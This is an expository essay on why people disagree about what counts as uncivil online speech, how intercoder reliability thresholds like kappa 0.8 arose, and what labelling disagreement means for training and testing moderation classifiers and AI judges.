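The memes also provide weaker support for separating tone from substance than the Brazilian comments Rossini studied. In the final labels, 31 percent of memes were both uncivil and intolerant, 13 percent were only uncivil and 6 percent were only intolerant. Five in six intolerant memes were therefore uncivil, compared with about half of the intolerant comments. If the two final labels are treated as two coders' ratings of a single concept, their kappa is about 0.6, which is higher than the junior annotator's agreement with either expert on incivility.

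Much of the overlap probably arises because the Hateful Memes dataset, a test set for detecting hate speech, contains few examples of polite discrimination. The separation is still useful for the remaining fifth of the memes. Herrmann and colleagues also cite Kern and colleagues (2023), who found that annotators agreed most when they classified tone and content at the same time. An annotator who can record that a meme is rude may feel less pressure to call it hateful as well.

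### How far to trust the published figures

To get the reliability coefficient they publish, researchers usually draft a codebook and have two coders apply it to a trial set. The coders discuss their disagreements, the researchers revise the codebook, and the coders try again on new documents until agreement is acceptable. Much of this is sensible, because coders need to learn what the researchers mean, but the final figure tends to overstate how well they agree. Suppose the coders' true alpha is 0.75 and a trial on a small sample has a one-in-six chance of producing 0.80 or more. A team that keeps testing until it reaches 0.80 has about an even chance of getting there within four trials, even if the coders never improve.

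The discussions cause a second problem if a machine is to apply the codebook. When coders talk through hard cases, they settle many small questions, such as whether "amateurish" is an aspersion, and may not write all the answers down. Their later agreement then reflects both the codebook and the conversations, but an AI judge receives only the codebook. A better test would give the codebook to new coders who had never met the first team, because the original pair's agreement can't show how well others would do with it.

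After the reliability test, a single coder often labels most of the material. Rossini measured agreement on about 5 percent of the comments. This common design saves labor, but it relies on coders to keep applying the same standard to the thousands of comments that nobody checks. Some well-known datasets have no overlap between coders. The Comparative Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to track parties' positions over time, had nearly all of its manifestos coded once, by one person. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* had to use a separate experiment with trained coders to estimate how reliable such codings are. Many other studies don't report agreement between coders at all.

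Researchers also make mistakes when they compile results. Papacharissi's article gives 0.86 for stereotypes and 0.91 for threats to rights, but Esau's table swaps these two figures and lists incivility overall at 0.89 instead of the article's 0.91. Papacharissi's abstract also mentions 287 discussion threads, while the method section describes 268 messages from 20 threads. These errors don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to build an argument on a difference of 0.02 between two studies.

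A bias the coders share, like that of the councillor's staff, matters most when researchers compare groups. Tufts University's *Left is Mean but Right is Meaner* (2011) reports Sobieraj and Berry's finding that commentators on both sides used outrage but that those on the right used it more. Readers can trust this comparison only if they know the coders would have treated the same remark the same way from either side. Researchers could check by swapping the names of the parties in a sample of passages and having new coders label both versions.

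How researchers handle disagreements between annotators affects the data that others later use. In Gerard and colleagues' study, two annotators working independently reached a mean kappa of 0.64 on a sample that GPT-5, a language model, had helped to select so that rare kinds of rhetoric would be well represented. Their kappa would probably have been lower on ordinary posts, where most of these kinds are scarcer. The researchers then adjudicated the disagreements and excluded those that remained unresolved.

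Excluding those cases makes the benchmark cleaner, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare how well models detect clear examples. But a platform also has to handle the excluded posts, on which careful people could not agree, so a model's benchmark score will probably overstate how well it would do on everything people post.

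## Why do people disagree about what is uncivil?

Raters may disagree about whether a comment is uncivil because they lack context or hold different standards. Some people also apply their standards unevenly, excusing behavior from their own side that they condemn in the other.

### An experiment on politicians' insults

Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2026), in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, asked 1,884 Americans to rate attacks by invented candidates for Congress. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a description and estimate how much each affects people's ratings. Participants saw two candidates side by side, each with a short series of tweets. Some tweets conveyed the candidate's character and how civil the campaign had been. The last always attacked the opposing party, either with an insult ("Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons") or with ridicule,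 such as a sarcastic tribute to the other side's "superior thinkers".

Participants rated how impolite, unacceptable, abnormal and wrong each attack was on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers combined these ratings into one incivility score, with impoliteness counting for half. The average score was 56, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23. Participants found the attacks fairly impolite (60) but not especially abnormal (46).

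Vargiu and colleagues registered six predictions before collecting the data, all based on the idea that people object less to conduct they expect. If so, an insult from an aggressive candidate would seem less uncivil than the same insult from a kind one.

| Feature of the attack | Predicted effect on incivility score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is a man, not a woman | Lower | No significant effect |
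| Speaker stresses strength over empathy | Lower | 4.2 points higher |
| Speaker is a political outsider | Lower | No significant effect |
| Attack answers an earlier attack | Lower | No significant effect |
| Attack concerns a moral issue, such as abortion | Lower | No significant effect |
| Campaign is already full of insults | Lower | 3.6 points higher |

None of the six predictions held, and two results were significant in the opposite direction. The researchers offer two explanations for these reversals. Participants may have judged the candidate and the tweet together, so that a harsh candidate made the tweet seem harsher. Or the descriptions may have made participants think about aggression just before they read the attack.

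Another result fits the idea that participants were partly grading the candidate. They felt about 6 points colder, on a 100-point scale, towards candidates who stressed strength. Vargiu and colleagues estimate that about half of this coldness came from seeing the attack as more uncivil. But people may also call a candidate's tweets rude because they dislike the candidate.

Party made the largest difference. Participants rated attacks from the opposing party 3.9 points more uncivil than attacks by a candidate whose party was undisclosed, and attacks from their own party 2.7 points less uncivil. If the scores follow a bell curve and anything above 60 counts as uncivil, about 49 percent of the speaker's opponents would call a typical attack uncivil, compared with 38 percent of the speaker's own side.

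Character, campaign and party together account for only about 3 percent of the variance in the scores, assuming each version of each feature appeared equally often. The rest must come from the wording of the six attacks, differences between participants, and inconsistency in how each participant used the sliders.

### Does incivility exist?

Vargiu and colleagues argue that incivility is only a "subjective and context-dependent perception", with no objective existence. The claim that incivility is subjective is separate from the claim that it depends on context, and the evidence for them differs.

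"See you after school" is an invitation from a friend and a threat from a bully. The meaning depends on the speaker, but the words and the circumstances together settle whether the bully made a threat. Context moved the ratings by 4 points, and four of the six features made no detectable difference. Even a shift of 40 points would have shown only that nobody can judge incivility from the text alone.

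To show that incivility is subjective, researchers would need to find people who know all the circumstances and still disagree, with none of them mistaken. The experiment offers some evidence that it is subjective. Participants who scored high on authoritarian aggression, roughly the belief that harming people is justified in defence of authority, rated the same kinds of attack as less uncivil. Each extra point on the seven-point authoritarian aggression scale went with an incivility rating 1.9 points lower, a difference of about 11 points between the two ends. Narcissism, populist beliefs and a feeling of being socially marginalized also went with lower ratings. These are correlations, and Vargiu and colleagues treat them as exploratory, but they suggest that people judge insults by different standards.

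There may still be a correct answer about what is uncivil, even when people's judgments differ. Someone coming in from the snow and someone coming out of a sauna will give different estimates of a room's temperature, though the room has only one temperature. The party effect in particular looks like a mistake by participants' own standards, since few people would defend a rule under which "morons" is ruder when the other party says it.

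The title's claim also rests more on a definition than on the data. Vargiu and colleagues define incivility as a breach of politeness norms that people evaluate as socially inappropriate. Before reporting any results, they infer from this definition that incivility can't be a fixed property of speech. That seems right, but grammar also depends on what people accept, and a learner can still be wrong about whether a sentence is good English. Similarly, a newcomer to the newspaper's comment section can be wrong about what its regular readers tolerate, and a survey of those readers would show it. If the readers split evenly, the survey would show that too, and a coder would have no further fact to discover.

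The title therefore overstates the findings, which show that surroundings and raters both affect judgments of an insult. The experiment can't show whether some wording is uncivil in nearly any setting, because every attack in it was an insult or ridicule. It included no polite criticism, slurs or threats. For a comment like "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't," the sceptical view is more plausible. Readers who rank courtesy above frankness could learn everything about the councillor, the writer and the vote and still disagree with readers who rank frankness higher.

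### Who disagrees with whom

Personality matters outside election campaigns too. In *Perceptions of Uncivil Discourse Online* (2020), Kate Kenski, Kevin Coe and Stephen Rains linked people's ratings of incivility to their gender and personality. People who scored high on agreeableness tended to react more strongly. A newspaper that hired three very agreeable coders would probably hide more comments than one with less agreeable coders.

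Partisanship has a better-documented effect. *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility* (Muddiman, 2017) reports two experiments, with 258 Americans in 2013 and 1,024 in 2015. Participants rated 24 one-sentence descriptions of political conduct from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). Muddiman varied the party but kept the conduct the same. In the first experiment, for instance, a Democratic participant might read that Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat, had called Republicans delusional, or that Nikki Haley, a Republican, had called Democrats delusional.

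In both experiments, participants rated the other party as more uncivil than their own by 0.83 standard deviations. The party gap in the study of candidates' tweets was only about 0.29. The results differ partly because Muddiman averaged each person's ratings over many statements. Averaging removes much of the noise in single answers, so the same gap in ratings equals more standard deviations.

A control group in each experiment read the statements without learning anyone's party. In the first experiment, its average rating was 3.31, almost the same as the 3.35 for the opposing party and well above the 2.90 for participants' own party. People seem to have been lenient toward their own party more than they were harsh toward the other. In the larger second experiment, they were both lenient toward their own party and harsh toward the other.

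Muddiman also asked whether the public shares the scholars' division between rudeness and offences against democratic norms. Participants rated both as uncivil, but rated rudeness as somewhat more uncivil (3.88 against 3.42 in the first experiment and 3.64 against 3.37 in the second), whichever party they were judging. Both camps of scholars are therefore describing something the public considers uncivil, although people give politeness more weight.

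The public, however, draws the boundary between personal rudeness and breaches of public norms somewhat differently. Muddiman had taken the statements from news coverage that trained coders had already sorted fairly reliably, with an alpha of 0.77 for personal rudeness and 0.78 for breaches of public norms. A factor analysis then grouped together statements that the same participants tended to rate highly. Of 16 statements that the coding scheme had placed clearly in one category, 4 ended up in the other. Airing phony television ads to spread rumours was grouped with shouting and name-calling, while telling opponents that they were wrong on most issues was grouped with refusing to compromise.

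Evidence on race and gender is harder to interpret. Gubitz (2022), in *Race, Gender, and the Politics of Incivility*, studied White Americans' reactions to uncivil remarks and later issued a correction that reversed a main result. In the corrected version, participants were more likely to call a remark uncivil when its target was Black, a woman or a member of their own party. Gubitz had originally reported in the abstract that they were less likely to do so when the target was Black.

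The experiment began as part of a dissertation, *Political incivility is a feature, not a bug* (Gubitz, 2021). Its 450 participants, all White Americans, each read six brief reports of one person directing an insult, a threat or a slur at another, with names chosen to signal race and gender. Those with strongly racist attitudes perceived less incivility when the target was a person of colour. If that result holds, the average for White raters obscures a group that leans the other way. The dissertation also contains the race result that Gubitz later corrected, so its related findings need some caution.

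The studies conflict on whether a speaker's gender affects how uncivil their remarks seem. Participants in the dissertation experiment found women's remarks more uncivil than men's, but Vargiu and colleagues found no effect. Gubitz's correction narrows a claim about Black women. Participants judged them the most uncivil speakers only when they were addressing White women. To capture this pattern, a model of incivility would have to include who is speaking to whom.

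A person's standard can also shift with what they have in mind. In another experiment from the dissertation, with 2,700 Black and White Americans, Gubitz reminded some participants of the history of disruptive protest in the Black community. Black participants who received the reminder were less likely to call many protest activities uncivil than Black participants who didn't, and less likely than White participants who did. The reminder may have led these Black participants to see blocking traffic as part of a tradition with a purpose, which could be a better-informed judgment or just a more sympathetic one.

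### Agreement on extreme cases

Massaro and Stryker are more hopeful in *Freedom of Speech, Liberal Democracy, and Emerging Evidence on Civility*. After a gunman wounded Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and killed six people in 2011, calls for more civil politics met constitutional, political and practical objections. Massaro and Stryker concluded that none of these objections was strong enough to stop the effort. Anyone who shares their view can reply to sceptics that rules can start with threats, which people agree about, even though they disagree about sarcasm.

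Survey evidence supports this up to a point. In *What Is Political Incivility?* (2016), Robin Stryker, Bethany Conway and J. Taylor Danielson reported that over 80 percent of the students they surveyed considered slurs and threats of harm very uncivil. Fewer than 40 percent said the same of interruptions and attacks on someone's character. If exactly 80 percent of students call something very uncivil, two students picked at random have a 68 percent chance of agreeing on whether it is. At 40 percent, their chance of agreeing is 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected if each answered by tossing a coin.

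The contrast may exaggerate how much people disagree about milder conduct, since a student who doesn't call an interruption very uncivil may well call it somewhat uncivil. It may also exaggerate how much they agree about extreme conduct. Calling a comment a threat already mostly condemns it, and moderators receive comments without that label. Nearly everybody condemns threats, but people may disagree about whether "I know where you park" is one.

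People judge even slurs by more than the word itself, though slurs look like the safest candidates for a rule based on wording alone. *Taming Uncivil Discourse* reports survey experiments prompted by a US Supreme Court case over whether a band could trademark its name, The Slants, a traditional slur against Asians. People judged such words less insulting when they believed the speaker meant to reclaim them.

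People therefore do agree on a core of uncivil acts, such as threatening someone or degrading them for their race, but a list of forbidden words only approximates this core. Most of what the newspaper's editors deal with falls outside it. A rule limited to the core would not hide the councillor comment or most of the name-calling and contempt that coders find in comment sections.

### Inferring raters' standards from their labels

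When raters do split, an editor would like to know whether they misread the task, found the rule unclear or hold different values. Asking them is expensive, and people often give reasons that had little to do with their decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each rater's working rules from the labels the rater has already given. Their subject is whether AI outputs are safe, which raises the same difficulties as civility. They call the result an annotator policy model and build it in four steps:

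1. They compile a list of concepts that might matter to a rater. For one dataset, a language model went through the texts and picked out relevant words and phrases, and the researchers merged near-duplicates (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition") until 483 concepts remained.
2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text. The marks are meant to be factual, recording that a text mentions a weapon and leaving open whether the mention is harmful.
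3. For each rater, they fit a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. One version is a set of rules, such as "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". The model treats a text as safe unless a rule applies.
4. They compare raters by listing the rules that appear in one person's model and not in another's.

If the newspaper used this method, it might find that one coder flags any remark about an official's intelligence, while another flags such remarks only when the writer offers no evidence. The editor could then ask the coders about that difference instead of rereading every comment they disagreed on.

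Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on AI judges. They told one judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. With five ordinary AI judges on two datasets, the models correctly predicted between 71 and 83 percent of labels they hadn't seen. The models did worse on texts that a judge had marked unsafe, which matter most for enforcement. The rule-based version identified between 47 and 78 percent of them, so its rules can leave out much of why a rater objects.

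The researchers then turned to people, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The users often tried to provoke the chatbot, and raters were supposed to judge only its reply. Comparing each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels revealed three recurring differences:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely.
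- Some marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the instructions, which did not specify whether changing the subject is an adequate reply.

They also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and ringed by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked this unsafe, while raters with a high school education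 or less marked it safe. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

The researchers acknowledge that the rules describe how raters differ but don't explain why. A person still has to judge whether a pattern is a misunderstanding. A rater who flags every conversation containing a bigoted user may have misread the instructions, or may think that any friendly reply to a bigot does harm, and either would produce much the same labels. Group comparisons need similar care, because different rules can fit the same labels about equally well. Oesterling and colleagues found that some rules unique to one group were alternative descriptions of conversations on which both groups agreed. They also warn against using group differences to predict what any individual will think.

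The method still narrows the question. Once an editor knows that a coder objects to changes of subject, the editor can find out in a short conversation whether the objection comes from a misreading or a conviction.

### What a machine can't learn from the text alone

Suppose the line "you absolute idiot" appears 100 times on a site, 70 times between joking friends and 30 times as abuse of a stranger. A machine that receives only the line must give the same verdict every time, so it will make at least 30 mistakes. A larger model or a million more labels won't reduce that minimum, but including the preceding messages might, because they would often show whether the people were joking.

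Context can't remove every error, because people who have it still disagree about some comments. If readers who know the whole exchange split 60 to 40 over the councillor comment, either verdict will contradict at least 40 percent of them. An editor can estimate how much context would help by having raters label a sample of comments twice, first alone and then with the thread, the article and some information about the writer. Disagreements that disappear the second time came from missing facts, and the rest need a decision about standards, unless the raters were careless.

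But some context can bias a judge. The writer's party would rarely change what an insult means, but people who know it judge their own side more leniently, and an AI judge trained on their labels may do the same. The newspaper therefore has good reason to withhold the writer's party. Ethnicity is a harder case because a judge may need it to recognize a reclaimed slur, but could also use it to hold some speakers to a stricter standard, as Gubitz's participants did with Black women addressing White women.

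Leaving out the party label doesn't fully hide the writer's party either, since a comment's position on guns or abortion often reveals it. The newspaper can check whether party affects the judge's verdicts with the same party swap that researchers can use on human coders. Even a judge that passes this test will probably seem unfair to many readers. In Muddiman's first experiment, people who didn't know a politician's party judged the conduct almost as harshly as opponents did, so the writer's supporters are likely to find an impartial verdict too severe.

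## How much disagreement can a training or enforcement target bear?

When a newspaper wants software to judge its comments, coders will disagree about how to label some of them, even if they are careful and have full context. Researchers usually decide whether the disagreement is acceptable by comparing alpha or kappa with a fixed cut-off. But the customary cut-offs come from a different kind of work, and labels that meet them can still be bad training data or a poor basis for hiding someone's comment.

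### Where 0.80 comes from

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, summarizes Klaus Krippendorff's 2019 advice. Researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667, can usually accept data at 0.800 or above, and should be stricter if the results could put someone's life at risk. Many researchers accept values between the two cut-offs for tentative conclusions.

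In *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (Krippendorff and Pooley, 2023), Krippendorff traces the higher number to a late-1960s study of television violence. George Gerbner, dean of the University of Pennsylvania's communication school, had recruited him to help with it. The coders disagreed so much that on one question the only answer they used reliably was "cannot code".

In an experiment, Brouwer then had coders classify television characters using complicated Dutch words, chosen because they had no English equivalent. Reliability should have been near zero, but it was 0.44. The coders may have guessed from the sound of the words, or put all the villains under whichever word looked nastiest. The team concluded that they could learn nothing from data with a reliability of 0.44, and that reliability had to be around 0.8.

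The experiment gives good reason to distrust agreement of 0.44, but no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9. It also raises doubts about some published figures, such as those in Herrmann and colleagues' meme study, where the junior annotator's agreement with either expert was at most 0.42. The tasks were too different to compare directly, and the junior annotator had at least learned what the categories meant, but agreement at that level can't by itself show that two people are applying the same concept.

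Gerbner objected to measuring reliability at all. He argued that the television industry made its programs ambiguous on purpose, so unreliable coding was a sign of the industry's success and not the researchers' fault. Krippendorff and the others replied that if the programs were ambiguous, coders should be able to record the ambiguity and should agree that it was there. The same dispute could arise over comment sections. The writer of the councillor comment may have worded it so that nobody can identify the insult exactly. Gerbner would be right that a split among coders then reflects something real about the comment. But a researcher who calls the comment ambiguous still needs evidence that other people would find it ambiguous.

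Krippendorff also gave a statistical reason for the cut-off. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) points to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Random coding errors weaken correlations. Suppose the true correlation between incivility and straying off topic is 0.30. If coders label both with a reliability of 0.8, a researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.24. At a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only about 0.15, which a modest sample could easily miss.

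*Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) urged computational linguists to follow content analysts in using kappa, and 0.8 became their customary threshold for hand-labelled data. But they mostly used such data to train and test classifiers, and in 2008 Reidsma and Carletta called the 0.8 rule irrelevant for that purpose. They also pointed out that Krippendorff's argument assumed random disagreement, which computational linguists had rarely checked for.

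### What a coefficient means if raters only slip

Suppose half of a set of comments are truly uncivil, and each rater mislabels a share *e* of the comments at random, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². Expected agreement is 0.5, so kappa is:

kappa = ((1 − e)² + e² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

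A kappa of 0.80 then corresponds to raters who each mislabel about 5 percent of comments, and 0.667 to raters who mislabel about 9 percent. The same raters get much lower kappas if incivility is rare.

| Each rater's error rate | Observed agreement | Kappa if half the comments are uncivil | Kappa if a tenth are uncivil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
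| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.17 |

If raters err 5 percent of the time and 100 of 1,000 comments are uncivil, each rater correctly flags 95 of those but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 civil ones. Nearly a third of each rater's flags are mistakes, and the other rater will usually not repeat them. Observed agreement is 0.905, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.14² + 0.86², or about 0.76. Kappa is therefore (0.905 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.61. A newspaper that required a kappa of 0.80 would need raters who err only 2 percent of the time. Its existing raters could also reach 0.80 if it tested them on a sample that was half uncivil, but their accuracy would be the same.

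Collecting more votes is a simple remedy for random errors. If each rater errs 20 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. The error rate falls to 5.8 percent with five raters and 3.3 percent with seven. On a balanced set of comments, two separate panels of five would reach a kappa of about 0.78, although two individual raters would reach only 0.36. Rejecting these raters for their low kappa would discard labels that five votes per comment could make nearly acceptable by the usual standard.

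### How a program can learn from bad labels

A developer training a classifier may not need several votes on each comment, because the program can pool evidence across comments. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out when this succeeds. In one of their examples, a customs official is learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller thoroughly, notes who was smuggling, and looks for a rule that fits the results, using features such as nervousness. Some results are wrong because the official overlooks a hidden stash or blames a traveller for contraband that somebody else put in the luggage. Angluin and Laird assume that each result has the same probability, η (eta), of being wrong, independently of the others, and that η is below one half.

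The official should choose the rule that contradicts the fewest results. Even the correct rule will contradict a share η of them, namely the wrong ones. A rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers will contradict:

η + d × (1 − 2η)

A wrong rule always contradicts more than η, the share of results that are wrong, as long as η is below one half. If 20 percent of results are wrong, the correct rule contradicts 20 percent of them, and a rule that misjudges a tenth of travellers contradicts 26 percent. If 40 percent are wrong, the figures are 40 and 42 percent. A small sample could easily miss a gap of 2 points, but the gap will show up in a large enough one. At one half the gap disappears, and no number of examples can distinguish the correct rule from the wrong one.

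Angluin and Laird turned this into a guarantee. Suppose the official is choosing among N possible rules, can tolerate a rule that misjudges a share ε (epsilon) of travellers, and accepts a probability δ (delta) of ending up with something worse. Then the following number of examples is enough:

examples = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

With 1,000 possible rules, a tolerance of 10 percent and a 5 percent risk of failure, about 5,900 examples are enough for the official if a fifth of the results are wrong, and about 53,000 if two fifths are. If all the results are correct, a simpler formula gives about 100. These numbers may be far more than necessary. They also don't show how many labels a newspaper should buy, since a modern classifier doesn't choose from a list of 1,000 rules.

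The formula does show that a low kappa can matter little. When half the items belong to each class, two raters who each err at rate η have a kappa of (1 − 2η)², so the number of examples in the guarantee is inversely proportional to kappa. A developer whose raters reach 0.36 would need 2.25 times as many labels as one whose raters reach 0.81. The extra labels may well cost less than finding and training better raters.

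But checking every possible rule against the examples can take impossibly long to compute. Angluin and Laird found a fast method for one important family of logical rules, and later researchers looked for others. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, extended this work and noted that Angluin and Laird's model of random noise had become common in machine learning experiments.

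### When the disagreement has a pattern

Angluin and Laird's guarantee holds only if labeling mistakes are unrelated to an example's content. Raters with different standards break that condition. Suppose 60 percent of raters consider sarcasm about officials uncivil and 40 percent don't. More data will make the program more likely to learn the majority's answer, but the mathematics can't establish whether it is right. That answer is correct by the stricter standard, under which 40 percent of the labels on sarcastic comments are mistakes, and wrong by the more lenient one, under which 60 percent are.

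Mistakes in the training examples do the most damage when an adversary chooses them. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no program is guaranteed to get its error rate down to 5 percent if an adversary controls 5 percent of the examples. Labels from raters with an unusual standard will usually do less damage than an adversary's, but like an adversary's, they are concentrated on a particular kind of comment instead of scattered.

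Reidsma and Carletta simulated the difference using 3,000 artificial items, each with a feature and a correct label from five categories. They altered some labels to imitate a coder's errors and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested the network on the other 1,000 against both the imitation coder's labels, which is how developers normally test a classifier, and the correct labels, which developers never have. They repeated this while varying the amount of error and how strongly the feature predicted the label.

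When the coder's errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the coder's, even at very low kappas. It had learned the real relationship and not the errors, so the ordinary test against the coder's labels counted some of its correct answers as wrong.

Reidsma and Carletta then made the coder overuse the rarest of the five labels. Real coders have such habits too. In transcripts of conversation, for example, one coder may habitually take "Yeah" as agreement while another takes it as a sign of listening. This time the network learned the coder's habit. Because the test labels contained the same habit, copying it counted as correct, and at lower kappas the measured accuracy was higher than the real accuracy. With a very strong relationship between feature and label, this happened only at kappas below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship,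 it happened between 0.67 and 0.80, a range many researchers tolerate. With a weak one, it could happen even above 0.80.

The simulation is much simpler than a comment section, with only one feature and one kind of bias. But the same problem would affect any newspaper that tests a classifier on labels from the coders who labeled its training data. If those coders flag too much sarcasm, a classifier that does the same will pass the test easily.

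Kappa can be the same whether raters make random errors or hold different standards. Suppose the newspaper's raters all agree about 800 of 1,000 comments, calling 380 uncivil and 420 civil. The other 200 are contested, and 60 percent of raters would call each of them uncivil. Two raters picked at random will agree on a contested comment with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Overall, they agree on 90.4 percent of comments, and since the average rater calls half of the comments uncivil, kappa is about 0.81. Raters who share the same standards but each mislabel a random 5 percent of comments also have a kappa of about 0.81.

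More votes affect the two sets of labels very differently. The table assumes that the newspaper draws new raters at random for each comment.

| Raters voting on each comment | Raters slip 5% of the time: wrong verdicts | Raters split 60/40 on a fifth of comments: contested comments labelled uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 101 | Practically none | 98% |

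When raters disagree because of random slips, a majority vote among five of them removes nearly all the mistakes. But when they disagree because they hold different standards, adding voters turns a 60 percent majority into nearly unanimous labels. Someone who saw only the verdicts of 101-person panels would conclude that the contested comments are plainly uncivil, although two in five raters disagree about each one. A second set of such panels would match the first almost perfectly, with an excellent kappa.

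Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise developers to study the disagreements. They suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. A relationship would mean that the disagreements contain a pattern, but finding none wouldn't rule one out, because the test misses some patterns, especially when few items have two labels.

The test won't work for a yes-or-no label. Whenever two coders disagree about whether a comment is uncivil, one must have said yes and the other no, so each label always predicts the other. An editor can instead count how often each coder said yes to the disputed comments. In the earlier example, two coders agreed on 84 of 100 comments. One called 26 uncivil, and the other called only 10 of those 26 uncivil, so the first coder said yes in all 16 disagreements. If the disagreements were random slips, equally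 likely in either direction, all 16 would go the same way about once in 33,000 trials. An even split, with each coder saying yes to 8, could still hide a systematic difference, because one coder might be strict about sarcasm and the other about swearing. The editor should therefore also sort the disputed comments by type.

### Proportions without a cut-off

Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), who want only to know what share of documents falls in each category, make a sharper criticism of cut-offs in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*. They object that researchers reach a threshold, often 70 to 80 percent agreement, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then treat the labels as free of error. They argue that this is unsafe unless agreement is nearly perfect. They do not object to the coefficients themselves or to training coders to agree more.

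Part of their argument is that agreement between coders doesn't guarantee accuracy. If two coders agree on a share *a* of documents, their average accuracy can be at most (1 + *a*)/2, which they reach if both are right whenever they agree and one is right whenever they disagree. Without further assumptions there is no useful minimum, since two coders can agree on every document and be wrong every time.

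Errors also distort proportions even when a coder is equally accurate on every category. In an example from the paper, 70 percent of documents belong to one category and 30 percent to another. One coder classifies 80 percent of each category correctly and reports that the larger category makes up 62 percent of documents. The other classifies 90 percent correctly and reports 66 percent. Both figures are too low because the larger category has more documents to misclassify, so it loses more to errors than it gains. Averaging the two figures gives 64 percent, which is less accurate than the better coder's figure.

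Grimmer and colleagues propose reporting an interval instead of the average, and they show that its width depends on what the researcher assumes. If each coder is right at least 65 percent of the time in each category, and nothing more is known, the share of the larger category could be anywhere from 45 to 98 percent. Assuming that each coder is equally accurate on both categories narrows this to between 64 and 97 percent. If the coders' average accuracy is also as high as their agreement allows, the interval is 70 to 76 percent. With only two categories, researchers can find the exact share, because correcting each coder's figures for that coder's errors must produce the same answer, and only the true share, 70 percent, fits both coders.

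On real data, the method can show much more uncertainty than a high agreement rate suggests. Grimmer and colleagues reanalysed labels from a study of news coverage of the economy, in which two coders had agreed on 88 percent of 121 articles. Each coder put the share of articles about inequality at 11 or 12 percent. The method's interval for that share ran from 7 to 12 percent when Grimmer and colleagues treated the 121 articles as the whole population, and from 0 to 19 percent when they allowed for another sample of 121 articles giving different results. The wider interval is deliberately cautious, since it takes the lowest and highest values from 100 resamplings of the articles. Even so, most researchers would have accepted 88 percent agreement and reported the 11 or 12 percent without qualification.

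The assumptions behind the narrow intervals are doubtful for incivility. Coders probably miss veiled contempt more often than they mistake friendly remarks for abuse, so their accuracy differs between categories. In one set of simulations where accuracy varied this way, the interval contained the true proportions only 65 percent of the time. Coders who share a bias, as those hired from the councillor's staff might, will also sometimes agree on the wrong answer, which the optimistic assumption rules out.

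Grimmer and colleagues also consider the case where there is no true answer because each coder interprets the categories in their own way. The same interval then shows the proportions under different blends of the coders' interpretations. This range is reasonable to report for a contested concept. A researcher could write that between 15 and 25 percent of comments are uncivil, depending on whose standard one applies. The range is less useful to a moderator, who has to leave each comment up or take it down.

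Krippendorff's own work contains part of a defence. Hayes and Krippendorff wrote that researchers should ask whether the unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows, not whether agreement is better than chance. Their software estimates the risk that the true alpha is below a researcher's chosen minimum. In their example of five observers rating newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent probability that the true value was below 0.80 but only about a 1 percent probability that it was below 0.70. The same ratings would be too unreliable for a project that needed 0.80 but acceptable for one that needed 0.70. Hayes and Krippendorff thus let the minimum depend on the research problem, but this doesn't answer the complaint that researchers who meet the minimum then ignore the remaining errors.

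Brouwer's experiment suggests a better reason for keeping a minimum level of agreement. A researcher could apply the interval method to his coders' labels and get a range for the share of television characters who fit a given Dutch word, but the range would be meaningless because the coders didn't know what the word meant. Correcting for errors makes sense only with some evidence that coders are trying to measure the same thing, and agreement well above 0.44 is part of that evidence.

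### When half the flags are wrong

An uncertainty interval can make an estimated proportion of uncivil comments usable despite labeling errors, but it doesn't help someone whose civil comment was hidden. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are truly uncivil, and a judge, human or machine, errs 5 percent of the time on civil and uncivil comments alike. It correctly flags 47 or 48 of the uncivil comments, but it also flags 47 or 48 of the 950 civil ones. About half of the comments it hides are therefore civil, even though it is right about 95 percent of all comments.

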